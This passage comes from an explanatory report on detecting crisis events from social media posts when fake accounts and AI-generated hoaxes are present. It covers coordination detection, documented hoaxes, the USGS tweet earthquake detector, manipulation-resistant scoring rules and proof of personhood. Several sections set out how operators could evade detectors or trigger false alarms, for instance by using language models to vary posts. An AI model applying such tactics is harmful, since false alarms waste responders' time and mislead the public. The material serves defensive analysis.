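This creates a bottleneck for real people too. If the trusted account is a fire service with 12 friends, at most 12 votes can reach it, so votes reporting a real fire could never meet a threshold of 13. SumUp therefore allows more votes through in an area around the trusted account, called the envelope. Any fake that gets inside the envelope can vote freely. When Viswanath and colleagues tested SumUp on three networks, its accuracy varied widely because fakes had ended up inside the envelope in some of them.

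### Accounts that act together

Comparing what accounts do can also reveal a common operator. Programs that compared accounts with one another caught nearly all of the marketing firm's accounts from the 2014 Rome election. A search for fakes with few real connections would have missed them, because most of their followers were genuine. One such program writes each account's history as a string of letters, with one letter each for tweets, replies and retweets, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share.

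Most detectors of coordinated behaviour build a network in which a link means that two accounts behaved alike unusually often. They choose a trace, such as retweeting the same posts, sharing the same web addresses or posting in the same minute, and calculate a similarity for each pair of accounts:

similarity = s / √(a × b)

a and b are the numbers of posts that the two accounts retweeted, and s is the number that both retweeted. The detector keeps the pairs above a threshold and flags groups of accounts in which most pairs remain.

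Suppose each of the operator's 13 accounts retweets 20 posts in a month, and any two of them have 15 in common. Their similarity is 15/20, or 0.75, and all 78 pairs stay in the network. Two unrelated users who each pick 20 posts at random from 10,000 have 0.04 in common on average, a similarity of 0.002. Two supporters of the harbour's football club who each retweet 20 of its 40 posts have about ten in common, a similarity of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 flags the operator's accounts but not the fans, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag both.

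Many detectors also give rare posts more weight, such as the logarithm of the number of users divided by the number who retweeted the post. Among 10,000 users, a post that half of them retweeted gets a weight of 0.7, and a post that only the 13 accounts retweeted gets 6.6. Sharing one rare post therefore counts as much as sharing nine or ten popular ones.

### When a real crowd looks coordinated

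Members of fan and activist groups often behave alike without any deception. The volunteers in India who posted ready-made tweets at an agreed time would form a dense group, although each was a real person. Event detection should still discount their tweets, because 600 people who copy the same text have not made 600 independent observations. Suspending their accounts would need a separate justification.

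Genuine emergencies are harder to handle because many independent witnesses post at nearly the same time. Suppose 30 residents post about an explosion at random times within ten minutes. Any two of them have a 10% chance of posting in the same minute, so about 44 of the 435 possible pairs will do so. Each resident has about a 5% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of sharing a minute with nobody, so a detector that treated a shared minute as evidence of coordination would flag about 95% of the witnesses.

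The witnesses also use the same few words and share the same photo, and many retweet the fire service. Because people in any burst act alike, the detector cannot tell from the burst alone whether they are independent. It has to compare how the accounts behaved beforehand.

Posting history can help tell the two cases apart if the operator reuses accounts. Suppose the town has 2,000 active users, and 30 of them, chosen at random, post about each event. Two events would then share fewer than one author on average (30 × 30 / 2,000 = 0.45). If the same 13 accounts appear in both, they are worth investigating. Some will be innocent, because the local newspaper and the fire service post about every event, so the detector would need a list of such accounts.

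### How operators can avoid detection

The operator's simplest way to evade coordination detection is to use each account once. New accounts have no shared history, and 13 more cost very little. Coordination detection therefore does little against the first false alarm, though it can prevent an operator from building up trusted accounts and reusing them.

An operator who wants to keep the accounts can make each one behave differently. A language model can write different posts for each account, which defeats comparisons of text, and random delays defeat comparisons of timing. Before the attack, the operator only has to keep the accounts from sharing the same posts and links. During the attack, the accounts have to report the same fire within ten minutes, just as real witnesses would.

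Some operators already seem to do part of this. The newer fake accounts in Cyabra's comparison interact less with one another, which weakens detectors that use replies and retweets between accounts.

Most test results come from operations that had already been caught. For example, Twitter had found the influence operations that Pote and colleagues studied, all of which date from before ChatGPT. Results on them cannot show how well the same methods would find an operator who had avoided everything that led Twitter to those operations.

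Access to data also limits how quickly a detector can work. Comparing 100,000 accounts that often post about a region means checking about five billion pairs, although the detector can skip pairs that have nothing in common. It can do this overnight and list suspicious groups before the next event. The list won't include accounts that first appear during the event, whether they belong to attackers or witnesses.

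## Crisis monitoring with fake and AI-generated reports

A crisis monitor can raise an alarm for something that never happened, or miss a real report among many other posts. Fake accounts can cause both errors, but the best-documented false alarms came from real accounts that a detector could reasonably treat as reliable.

### False alarms from trusted accounts

In 2013, a false tweet from the hijacked Associated Press (AP) account reported two explosions in the White House and briefly sent US share prices down. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the account had nearly two million followers, and Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* reports that users retweeted the message 4,000 times in under five minutes. These retweets would have further raised the tweet's score in an engagement-weighted detector. As far as anyone knows, they were genuine,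 but they added no evidence because the people who sent them knew only what the AP account had posted.

At least one commercial detector, Dataminr, sent out the false news. Many newsrooms use its alerts, and its clients also included hedge funds and government agencies. According to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Dataminr alerted these clients to the explosions and almost immediately sent a second alert that the news might be wrong, before AP had announced the hack. Some of the news feeds that trading programs read also took the source's reputation into account, which in this case would have made the false report look more reliable. Share prices recovered within about five minutes. Karppi and Crawford (2015), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, caution that the speed of the crash and the secrecy of the programs make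 it hard to prove what caused it.

The false message never appeared on AP's news wire, so anyone who checked the wire would have had reason to doubt it. Checking only on Twitter might not have helped, because the hackers had also broken into a second AP account, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

On 22 May 2023 a Twitter account that called itself a news organisation posted a picture, probably AI-generated, of smoke beside a building that it said was the Pentagon. The account had a blue check mark, which anyone could buy by then, so nobody had to hijack a verified account. Cyabra, which analyses fake accounts, found about 3,785 accounts that mentioned the false story. Dozens of them had check marks, but they showed no sign of coordination, and a single account seems to have been enough to start the story (Saliba 2023, *How verified accounts helped make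 fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral*). A search for coordinated accounts would therefore have found nothing to remove.

Weighting by followers would have worsened this false alarm about an explosion at the Pentagon. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers, and an account posing as Bloomberg News also shared it. The S&P 500 briefly fell by 0.3%, according to Marcelo (2023), in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*.

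The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says the official denial came within 20 minutes. The 20 minutes presumably run from when the claim began to spread widely, since the earliest post ABC News found dates from about 8:42. Even 20 minutes is twice as long as the harbour town's detection window.

### Fake pictures that sent out the police

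The AP and Pentagon hoaxes moved markets, but none of these reports mentions rescue crews setting out because of them. Some much smaller hoaxes did waste responders' time. In Qinghai, in western China, a man used AI to make a photo of himself in the Yellow River so that his wife would think he was attempting suicide, and police began a full-scale search. The source is a short machine-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026). In October 2025 a woman in Anhui sent her husband an AI picture of a homeless man entering their home, and he called the police (Zhu (2025), *AI 'Homeless Man' Prank in China Triggers Police Response*). Both pictures were private jokes or threats between spouses, so no event detector was involved.

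A third case, in Sichuan, is closer to what a crisis monitor has to deal with. On 23 July 2026, police in the Pengshan district of Meishan found that residents were sharing a short video of a local park under water. Officers went to the park and found the river calm and the roads undamaged. According to the broadcaster CCTV, the man behind the video photographed the real park, had an AI program add the flood, tagged the post with the local area, and told people in the comments that it showed this park (央视新闻's *AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026)).

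He was a real local resident with one account, so a bot filter would have had no reason to remove him. The location was correct, and he answered questions. The false alarm led to one police visit, which is a small burden in a quiet week but could matter if dozens of such videos appeared during a real flood.

### Real reports under the noise

Suppose the harbour town floods, and in one hour 20 people post that they are trapped. Another 180 posts make similar claims but are fake, old or about somewhere else. One person on duty, who needs two minutes to check a post, can check 30 in an hour. If they check the posts in random order, those 30 will include three genuine calls on average. Without the other 180 posts, they could check all 20 genuine calls in 40 minutes. Sorting the posts by retweets helps only if genuine calls get more retweets than dramatic fakes, and a trapped resident with 40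 followers probably gets few.

Bots have not always made crisis monitoring worse. For the master's thesis *Broker Bots*, Mittal (2014) identified bots by hand among the most active accounts during five events of 2013 and 2014, including the Boston Marathon bombings, a tornado in Oklahoma and a cyclone in India. Most of the bots passed on information from trusted and verified sources. During the Boston bombings they rarely picked up rumours, and those that did were late. The study covered only very active accounts, so it could have missed quieter ones set up to deceive.

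Kitzie, Karami and Mohammadi (2018), in *Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND*, collected seven million tweets after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Botometer classed 5% of a sample of 117,261 accounts as bots, and only about one in nine of the bots they checked had been retweeted. After removing doubtful cases, the researchers had 408 bots with 36,627 retweets. About 59% of the retweets were of posts meant to provoke anger, while 11% were of posts that gave facts about the shooting. Botometer classed 93% of the users who had retweeted the bots as human. Botometer's errors affect all these numbers. Collection also began two days after the shooting, so the data cover the argument that followed rather than the first reports.

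AI-generated pictures and videos now add to the noise in many disasters. After the Texas floods of July 2025, a TikTok account that promised the "fastest and most accurate" disaster updates used a clip of a bridge collapse that was online before the floods (EBU Spotlight's *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement*). In August 2026, Nicholas found AI images and old clips from other countries among many genuine pictures (*Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*). These fact-checks show that people saw false pictures, but not that anyone sent help to the wrong place.

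### The floods in China in 2026

The floods in southern China in July 2026 are the most extensive recent case. Caixin Global's *China Floods Leave 39 Dead and Spark Warnings Over Escaped Animals* (2026) reported 39 deaths in the Guangxi region, 26 of them from the collapse of the Liulan reservoir. AI-generated videos showed bodies floating in the water and floods in places that had none. Hundreds of snakes escaped from a breeding farm, and a fake story about crocodiles followed, so someone on duty who dismissed all strange reports would have missed the real escape.

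*网警发20起涉汛涉灾谣言案例* (管, 2026) reprints 20 cases of disaster rumours that China's Ministry of Public Security published on 23 July. The first five were all AI videos, and the police said the motive in each case was to gain attention and followers. One man in Shanxi invented a broken railway bridge in Chongqing, hundreds of kilometres away. But three of the five made up a disaster in their own area, so a detector that gave more weight to local accounts would have promoted their posts. A detector that weighted accounts by followers would also have given them more weight for any followers they gained.

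The police say that each video frightened local people and disrupted flood relief. They use the same sentence in all five cases and do not say which operation was disrupted or how, so this is weak evidence of harm. Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response in China*, which relies on the BBC, reports a more specific consequence, that people rushed to buy emergency supplies after videos falsely claimed widespread power cuts.

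Forged official notices could do more damage than dramatic videos, because people act on them. In August the police announced 15 more cases. A man in Shenzhen had used AI to alter the city's typhoon safety notices, and someone in Qingyuan had made up school and business closures (Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China’s cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026)). The Global Times, a state newspaper, says the altered notices affected relief work but gives no details either.

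None of these sources describes a rescue team that missed a genuine call because of fake posts. This does not mean such misses are unlikely, since a call that nobody reads leaves little trace. The documented harm to responders is wasted trips and searches, and most of the other documented harm is fear, confusion and some lost money.

The *World Disasters Report 2026* from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) is about harmful information. Its chapter *From context to consequence* (IFRC, 2026) reports that it is often unclear whether posts about a crisis come from people who are in it, relatives abroad or strangers with an interest in the outcome, a problem that affects any monitor. A community member in China told the IFRC that people fed old disaster photos into AI tools because views bring in money.

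Some campaigns target responders. When wildfires destroyed about 30% of the homes in Jasper, Canada, in 2024, a coordinated campaign falsely claimed that the Canadian Red Cross was absent and that donations would not reach the town. The organisation corrected the claims as they appeared and later found in surveys that local trust in it had risen. The campaign could have reduced donations, but it did not report a false emergency.

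### The USGS earthquake detector

The US Geological Survey (USGS) built an earthquake detector that limits the damage from false reports mainly by restricting what happens after an alarm. *Twitter earthquake detection* (Earle, Bowden and Guy, 2011) explains that the detector collects tweets containing "earthquake" or its equivalent in other languages, and discards any with a link, a retweet mark or the @ sign. The remaining tweets should come mostly from people who felt the shaking, not from people who read about it. The detector does not use follower counts.

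The detector then compares the last minute with the hour before it:

C = STA / (m × LTA + b)

STA, the short-term average, is the number of tweets in the last minute. LTA, the long-term average, is the average number per minute over the preceding 60 minutes. The constants m and b set the sensitivity, and the detector raises an alarm when C exceeds 1. At the moderate setting, m is 4 and b is 10. After an hour with no earthquake tweets, more than 10 in a minute set off an alarm. If people have been posting 5 a minute about an earlier earthquake, it takes more than 30.

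Earle and colleagues ran this on tweets from August to November 2009 and checked every alarm against seismic catalogues. They called an alarm verified if the catalogues listed an earthquake that people in the area could have felt. Because some regions have few seismometers, they called an alarm possible if the tweets looked right but no catalogue had a match. The table's precision figures are calculated from their counts. The lower figure treats possible earthquakes as false and the higher one as real.

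| Setting | Verified | Possible | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 61 | 10 | 75 | 42% to 49% |
| Moderate | 48 | 3 | 2 | 91% to 96% |
| Conservative | 18 | 1 | 0 | 95% to 100% |

The settings were chosen using the same tweets the detector was tested on, so the results are probably somewhat flattering. Both false alarms at the moderate setting came from honest people. One was caused by an earthquake drill in California, and the other by the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle, when many users tweeted that it was not an earthquake and the detector counted their denials as reports.

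The detector missed most of the 5,175 earthquakes in the USGS catalogue for the period, but most of the earthquakes listed were too weak or too remote for anyone to feel. About three quarters of the detections came within two minutes, while the USGS needed between two and 20 minutes to publish a location and magnitude from its instruments.

The live version did slightly worse than the test. After more than two years, it was detecting two or three felt earthquakes a day, and 9% of its detections were false (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2014, *Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets*). That is roughly one false alarm every four days.

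Neither test involved an attacker, and the formula would not stop one. In a quiet hour, 11 tweets in one minute are enough to trigger a detection, and they could all come from the same account because the detector counts tweets rather than users. An attacker could also hide a real earthquake by raising the threshold. Slowly increasing the volume to 20 tweets a minute and keeping it there for an hour would raise the threshold from 10 to 90.

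A successful attack would achieve very little, however, because the alarm goes to USGS staff, who compare it with seismometer readings. *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch*, a description of the system on a US government site, explains that the centre can't issue a public alert or trigger a response without verified measurements. Staff also suspect a false alarm when instruments report an earthquake in a populated area and nobody there tweets about it, according to Twitter's company blog.

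### Systems that combine several sources

The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) uses tweets as one signal among several. Its LastQuake system also detects sudden surges in visits to its websites and app, because people who feel shaking look for information at once. In a test on more than 1,500 earthquakes from 2016 and 2017, these crowd signals alone were 85% accurate, and adding seismic data raised this to 97%, MIT Technology Review reported. The combined method was still more than a minute faster on average than seismic data alone, according to an article in *Science Advances* by István Bondár of HUN-REN EPSS.

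When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey on 6 February 2023, LastQuake detected a surge in visits to its websites and app within 70 seconds, before any seismic data had arrived (SCOR Foundation's *How was LastQuake used in the immediate aftermath*). Followers and retweets do not affect that signal. To fake it, an attacker would have to imitate visits from many internet addresses in the right region and would have no public count to show whether the attempt was working.

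The European health agency ECDC has no instrument that registers an outbreak, so it relies on its staff to check alerts. This protects the public from false alarms but takes analysts' time. In the 2020 study of ECDC's old Twitter tool, analysts checked about 11 of some 270 alerts a day. Someone who faked 11 plausible outbreaks a day would have doubled their work, even if no false warning reached the public. Reuters' automatic disaster feed had no such check, so a convincing fake would have reached its financial clients directly.

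### Hazards with and without sensors

Earthquake reports are the easiest to check because seismometers do not depend on what anyone posts. Flood reports are harder because a river gauge measures the water level at only one point and may not show whether a nearby street or park is flooded, which is why the police in Pengshan had to go and look. Physical evidence can still settle larger questions, such as what caused a flood. After the flood in Nepal and Tibet in August 2026, an AI video showed a missile destroying a dam, but the USGS had found that a collapsing glacier caused the flood (VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026)).

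No instrument of this kind exists for most attacks, riots or rumours of disease. Another person or institution then has to check the report, as the fire department did in the Pentagon case. This takes longer and works only if the institution tells the truth. During the floods in Guangxi, officials asked local journalists to describe the breach in the Liulan dam as an "opening" or a "gap", according to a BBC report relayed by Outlook India. A monitor that waited for official confirmation of a dam failure might have received a much milder account than the one residents were posting.

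Reports of unrest may be the hardest to verify because genuine footage can support a false claim. The IFRC chapter describes how people reposted videos of fires in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh as footage of attacks in Tripura, India. The videos were genuine, so software that looks for signs of AI would not flag them. Someone who knows the camps could recognise the place, but humanitarian organisations have given less priority to tracking rumours there as funding has fallen since 2021.

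### Less data since 2023

Checking reports also became harder when Twitter restricted access to its data. In January 2023 Twitter cut off some outside applications without warning, including Seerist, which monitors security risks for companies. Seerist got its most urgent feeds back after about two days and the rest after five (Seerist, *Twitter Access Down for Third Party Applications*, 2023).

Twitter's plan to charge for data became public while rescuers needed that data. Akin Ünver, a social scientist in Istanbul, was using tweets to make maps for the relief effort after the February earthquake when he heard that free access would end (Nature's *Researchers scramble as Twitter plans to end free data access*). The charges also threatened useful bots, such as a Japanese earthquake alert with more than three million followers, which a software developer started as a hobby in 2007 (Fortune,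 2023).

One lasting effect is that ECDC, having moved to Bluesky, now watches a smaller network, where fewer witnesses are likely to post. The loss of detail about accounts may matter just as much. To check whether an unknown witness is real, a monitor needs to see their older posts, their followers and which other accounts behave like theirs, all data that Twitter once gave researchers for free. The follower count is still on every profile, so a monitor that can no longer afford the rest may rely on it more, although it is among the cheapest things to fake.

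## Detectors built to tolerate fake accounts

No filter removes every fake account, so a detector also needs a scoring rule that still works when some of the posts are fake. Rahimizadeh and Shayegan's formula does not meet this requirement. In the harbour town, four new accounts with the town's name in their profiles scored 4.0, while a real fire reported by a newspaper and a television channel scored 3.674.

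The calculations below apply several repairs to the same invented posts. Each repair changes the scale of the scores, so each calculation sets the threshold at 95% of the real fire's score, about the same margin as in the original example.

### Logarithms instead of raw counts

The simplest repair takes the logarithm of the follower and retweet counts before scaling them:

scaled count = log(1 + count) / log(1 + largest count)

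With logarithms, an account with 100,000 followers counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100, instead of 1,000 times as much. The witness on the quay gets 0.129 points for having 40 followers, instead of almost nothing, and the fire's total score is 4.890. Logarithms also reduce the effect one celebrity has on everybody else's score. When a footballer with 10 million followers enters the data, the follower part of the fire's score falls from 1.065 to 0.761, compared with a fall from 0.442 to 0.004 under the original formula.

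The drawback is that the first followers someone buys now add the most to the score. In 2013 and 2014, 1,000 followers cost $2 to $22. They now give an account 60% of the follower score of an account with 100,000, compared with 1% under the original formula. An attacker doesn't need to buy followers, because posts can still get the point for location for free, and five posts with that point pass the new threshold of 4.65.

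### One vote per author and per group

All five posts could come from one account. Counting only each author's highest-scoring post prevents this with little loss, since a person who posts four updates is still one witness. The attacker then needs five accounts, which cost 50 cents in total at the average verification price for X.

The detector can apply the same rule to accounts that seem to act together, for example because they retweeted the same rare posts last month. The group then counts as much as its highest-scoring member, so 500 linked accounts count no more than one would. The attacker then needs five accounts with no visible connection. New accounts have no history to compare, but the detector could treat all accounts less than a month old as one group, which would force the attacker to prepare at least four older ones.

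This rule can also reduce the weight of real reports. People who open an account during a flood would all share one vote. Suppose the detector groups the harbour town's newspaper with the television channel because they regularly share each other's posts. The fire then loses the channel's 1.5 points, its score drops to 3.39, and the detector misses it.

### Weights from trusted accounts

The detector could also replace the follower count with a measure of who the followers are. The survey *Event Detection and Retrieval on Social Media* describes a detector by Zhang and colleagues that uses PageRank for this, but fake accounts can raise their PageRank by following one another.

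Suppose instead that the town's emergency staff keep a list of 300 local accounts they have checked, such as schools and shopkeepers. An author gets 0.2 points of trust for each listed account that follows them, up to a maximum of 1. Adding this trust to the old formula would achieve nothing, because the free point for location would remain. The detector has to multiply the two:

score = Σ (trust × location match)

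If two listed accounts follow the witness, and at least five follow the newspaper and the television channel, the fire scores 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.9. Accounts that no listed account follows score zero, however many there are. To pass the threshold, the attacker needs ten follows from listed accounts, for example five for each of two fakes.

Those follows may be easy to get. Users of the Chinese network Renren accepted 26% of friend requests from fakes, and if the people on the list followed back at the same rate, about 40 attempts would be enough. A single shopkeeper who follows everyone back could support ten fakes, so the detector should let each listed account vouch for only one author per event. SumUp, the voting system Tran, Min and colleagues describe in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, sets a similar limit and also uses feedback from users about votes.

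| Scoring rule | Score of the real fire | Threshold | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 3.674 | 3.5 | One new account that posts four times |
| Logarithms | 4.890 | 4.65 | One new account that posts five times |
| Logarithms, one vote per author | 4.890 | 4.65 | Five new accounts |
| Logarithms, one vote per group | 4.890 | 4.65 | Five accounts with no visible connection |
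| Trust multiplied by location | 1.9 | 1.81 | Ten follows from listed accounts |

### What strict weights do to the first witness

The trust rule also applies to honest people. If each resident on the quay has one listed follower, ten of them must post to raise the alarm, compared with four under the original formula. At one post a minute, the alarm comes six minutes later. Tourists, foreign sailors and people who have just moved to the town have no listed followers, so their posts do not count.

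As with raw follower weights, the detector would often react only when the newspaper posted. It could also suppress many genuine alerts based on a single post, such as the 24 from the European health agency's old Twitter tool.

One compromise is to use two thresholds. A low, unweighted threshold alerts the person on duty, who can look at the posts. A high threshold with strict weights triggers automatic actions, such as public warnings. Fake accounts can then easily waste staff time but are less able to cause a public false alarm. This works only if someone is on duty and has time to look, and emergency agencies often lack staff.

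### Deletions, waiting and confirmation

Just before raising an alarm, a detector can check whether each post still exists. It can then ignore posts deleted within minutes, like those behind Turkey's fake trends. In the harbour town, an attacker would need just as many accounts, but the posts would have to stay up until the check, giving other users time to contradict them. The check takes one more request to the platform per post. It also drops honest people who delete a post to fix a typing error and, rightly, those who delete one because they were mistaken.

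Waiting longer helps only if something happens during the wait that the attacker does not control. In the Pentagon hoax of 2023, the official denial came after about 20 minutes, so a detector that waited half an hour would have picked it up. Counting retweets for longer, with no other check, helps the attacker. Waiting would defeat the purpose of earthquake detection, since Toretter was only about five minutes ahead of television.

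Confirmation from an independent source works better. In the harbour town's year of faked bursts, the detector found 15 of 20 fires and raised 35 false alarms. Heat sensors on the quay register 80% of fires and give a false reading in 1% of ten-minute periods. If the detector raised an alarm only when the sensors also reacted, it would find 12 fires and raise a false alarm about once in three years. Precision would rise from 30% to 97%, and recall would fall from 75% to 60%.

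The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated to the posts. A news site that repeats what it read on X violates this assumption, as did the 4,000 retweets of the false Associated Press tweet. For a riot or a rumour of disease, there may be no suitable second source.

### Limiting the damage each account can do

All the rules so far give an account the same weight whether it was right or wrong last time. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise an algorithm they published in 2007 that takes past accuracy into account. They designed it for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. In an event detector, posts would replace ratings, and the person on duty would later record whether the event had happened.

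The algorithm, called the Influence Limiter, measures how much each report moved the detector's estimate and whether that brought the estimate closer to the truth. It then limits the account's next report:

largest possible damage = net benefit of all earlier reports + c / n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the detector has to withstand, and c is the total damage it is designed to tolerate from them. A new account starts with an allowance of c/n. An account that uses this up on a false report has no influence left, so n fakes together can never do more than c in net damage.

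Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so each new account has an allowance of 0.01. The error is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there isn't. The detector puts the chance of a fire at 5%, and a report from an unlimited account would raise it to 40%. If there were no fire, the error would rise from 0.0025 to 0.16, far more than the allowance. The limiter therefore lets a new account raise the estimate only to 11%.

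If the fire is real, the account has reduced the error by 0.114, and that amount is added to its allowance. In the same situation next time, it can raise the estimate to 36%, and the third time it has its full influence. Buying followers doesn't speed this up. Repeating other people's reports adds little to the allowance, because once the estimate is at 95%, another report can reduce the error by at most 0.0025.

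Fake accounts can still combine their allowances. Ninety new accounts could raise the estimate from 5% to 95%, a level Toretter reached with three reports. But it would also take 90 honest new accounts to raise the estimate that far.

Resnick and Sami calculated that, over all of a genuine rater's reports, the limiter discards an amount of useful information at most proportional to log(n/c). With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 only doubles this limit. The loss falls mostly on a rater's early reports, so it matters little for someone who reports every week but a lot for a witness who reports only one fire in a lifetime.

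They also proved that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better. It takes many reports to distinguish a new rater who knows something from one who is guessing. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore all raters.

Two further weaknesses matter for crisis monitoring. The guarantee limits only net damage, so an operator can report several small fires correctly and then use the credit to promote one false evacuation order. Counting errors about serious events more heavily would require the operator to earn more credit first. The algorithm also measures only a report's immediate effect. If a fake post persuades ten residents to repeat it, the detector attributes much of the resulting error to the residents. Resnick and Sami list such indirect effects as a problem for future work.

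### Estimating reliability from agreement

The Influence Limiter needs someone to record what really happened. Truth discovery methods need only the reports, from which they estimate both which accounts are reliable and which events are real. *On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) describes a version for yes-or-no questions.

Each account has two unknown probabilities: how often it reports an event that is real, and how often it reports one that is not. Given a guess at these, the probability that an event is real is

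P = A × d / (A × d + B × (1 − d))

A is the probability of the observed pattern of reports and silences if the event is real, B is the same probability if it is not, and d is the share of reported events that are real. The program then revises its estimate for each account from the results, recalculates the results for each event, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two careful accounts report half of all real events and 5% of false ones, two careless accounts report 30% of both real and false ones, and d is 0.5. If only the careful accounts report a fire, the probability that it is real is 99%. If only the careless accounts report it, the probability is 22%. A simple count would treat both cases alike, because each has two reports.

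Wang and colleagues tested the method on more than 600,000 tweets from New York during Hurricane Irene in 2011. They removed retweets, grouped similar tweets, and selected the most credible tweet of each hour. The selected tweets covered all ten news events that they had chosen by hand. This is limited evidence that the method works, partly because they do not report how many of the other selected tweets were true. There were probably close to 190 selected tweets in total, since the collection ran for about eight days. Half of the ten matching tweets also contained links, so some probably passed on what news sites had already published.

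Like Toretter's formula, the method assumes that reports are independent, but reports from Sybil accounts are not. The program starts by treating every account as twice as likely to report a real event as a false one, so each report doubles the odds. Thirteen fakes that report an invented fire multiply the odds by 8,192, while three real witnesses to another fire multiply them by 8. In the next round, the fakes look reliable because they reported a fire that the program now rates as real, and honest accounts that said nothing look as if they missed it. Wang and colleagues suggest grouping accounts that depend on one another and treating each group as a single source. This is the same idea as the cap on groups, and the groups are just as hard to find.

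According to *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017), most research on truth discovery assumed that nobody attacks the system, although anyone can join. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on a method that gives more weight to people whose ratings are close to the consensus. In one data set, 38 people had rated the mood of 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding about four malicious accounts, or 10% of the raters, raised the average error to 93.69 points.

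One defence proposed by Fang and colleagues divides the raters into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group, and takes the median of these averages. Suppose eight real accounts report that the water level in a harbour is 1 metre and two fake accounts report 5 metres. The plain average is 1.8 metres. With five groups of two, the fakes can distort at most two groups, so the median stays at 1 metre. Fakes would need to be in three groups to change it.

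This defence suits questions that everyone answers, such as how high the water is. It is harder to apply to a fire, because people post when they see one but hardly anyone posts that there is none. If there is no fire, the 13 fakes may be the only accounts that post about one.

### Proof of personhood

Many of these problems would shrink if each account belonged to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows this without revealing who the person is. An institution such as a tax office checks, at least partly offline, that someone is a real person and issues them at most one credential. The holder's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, so neither the websites nor the issuer can link the person's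 accounts.

If X gave a mark to one account per credential, a detector could count only marked accounts, and 13 of them would belong to 13 different people. If X suspended someone's account, that person could not get a second mark. However, Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. If X accepted three issuers and someone could get a credential from each, five people could control 13 marked accounts.

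The theory of proof of personhood is still young. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, as the start of a rigorous foundation. The best-known system in use is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its Orb device photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not registered before. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, World had verified over 17 million people by February 2026, about 0.2% of the world's population. If they were spread evenly, a harbour town of 20,000 would have about 40, and a detector that counted only verified people would miss nearly every fire.

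Wider coverage seems unlikely soon. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported in June 2026 that World is concentrating on business customers and plans to shrink its presence in most of its markets. In October, World made a check for video calls generally available to companies that use Zoom. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the check works.

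An attacker can buy verified identities from real people instead of faking them. The Block reported in 2023 that World, then called Worldcoin, had found "a few hundred instances" of people signing up for an ID that went to somebody else. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* gives prices as low as $30 per scan. At that price, 13 verified identities cost $390, or 300 times as much as 13 phone verifications on X, which would deter a prankster but hardly a government.

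The most thorough study of such trading concerns Idena, a blockchain project that gave each verified person one account. Every one to three weeks, all participants solved picture puzzles at the same time, so one person could hardly maintain more than two or three accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman report in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that no bots got through between August 2019 and May 2022. But operators paid people to solve the puzzles and then controlled their accounts, for rewards of at most $2 to $14 per session. By the end, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts. Nikulin founded Idena, so the finding goes against his own interest.

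Idena paid every account a regular reward, which gave operators a reason to collect them. X accounts earn no such reward, so fewer people might collect them, but anyone planning a false alarm could still pay the same few dollars.

**AI use of verified accounts.** A person can also sign up for an account marked as human and then let a language model run it. Adler and colleagues concede that a platform would find this hard to notice. They also see a legitimate use, in which a credential shows that a real person is responsible for an AI assistant. According to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, World's October 2026 products include such a check for AI agents. For a crisis monitor, such a credential would show that someone is responsible for the account, but not that anyone saw the event it reports.

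**Objections.** About 850 million people have no official identity document. Adler and colleagues warn that refugees in particular might struggle to get a credential, yet refugee camps are among the places where humanitarian organisations most need reports. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, and other people might dismiss anything an unmarked account posts. Even users with a credential might fear that someone could trace it to them, and so say less.

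Regulators have objected to how World recruited people. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there, and that October the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order. Torpey reports that in both 2025 cases the authorities found that offering people cryptocurrency had undermined their consent.

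### Paid badges and country labels

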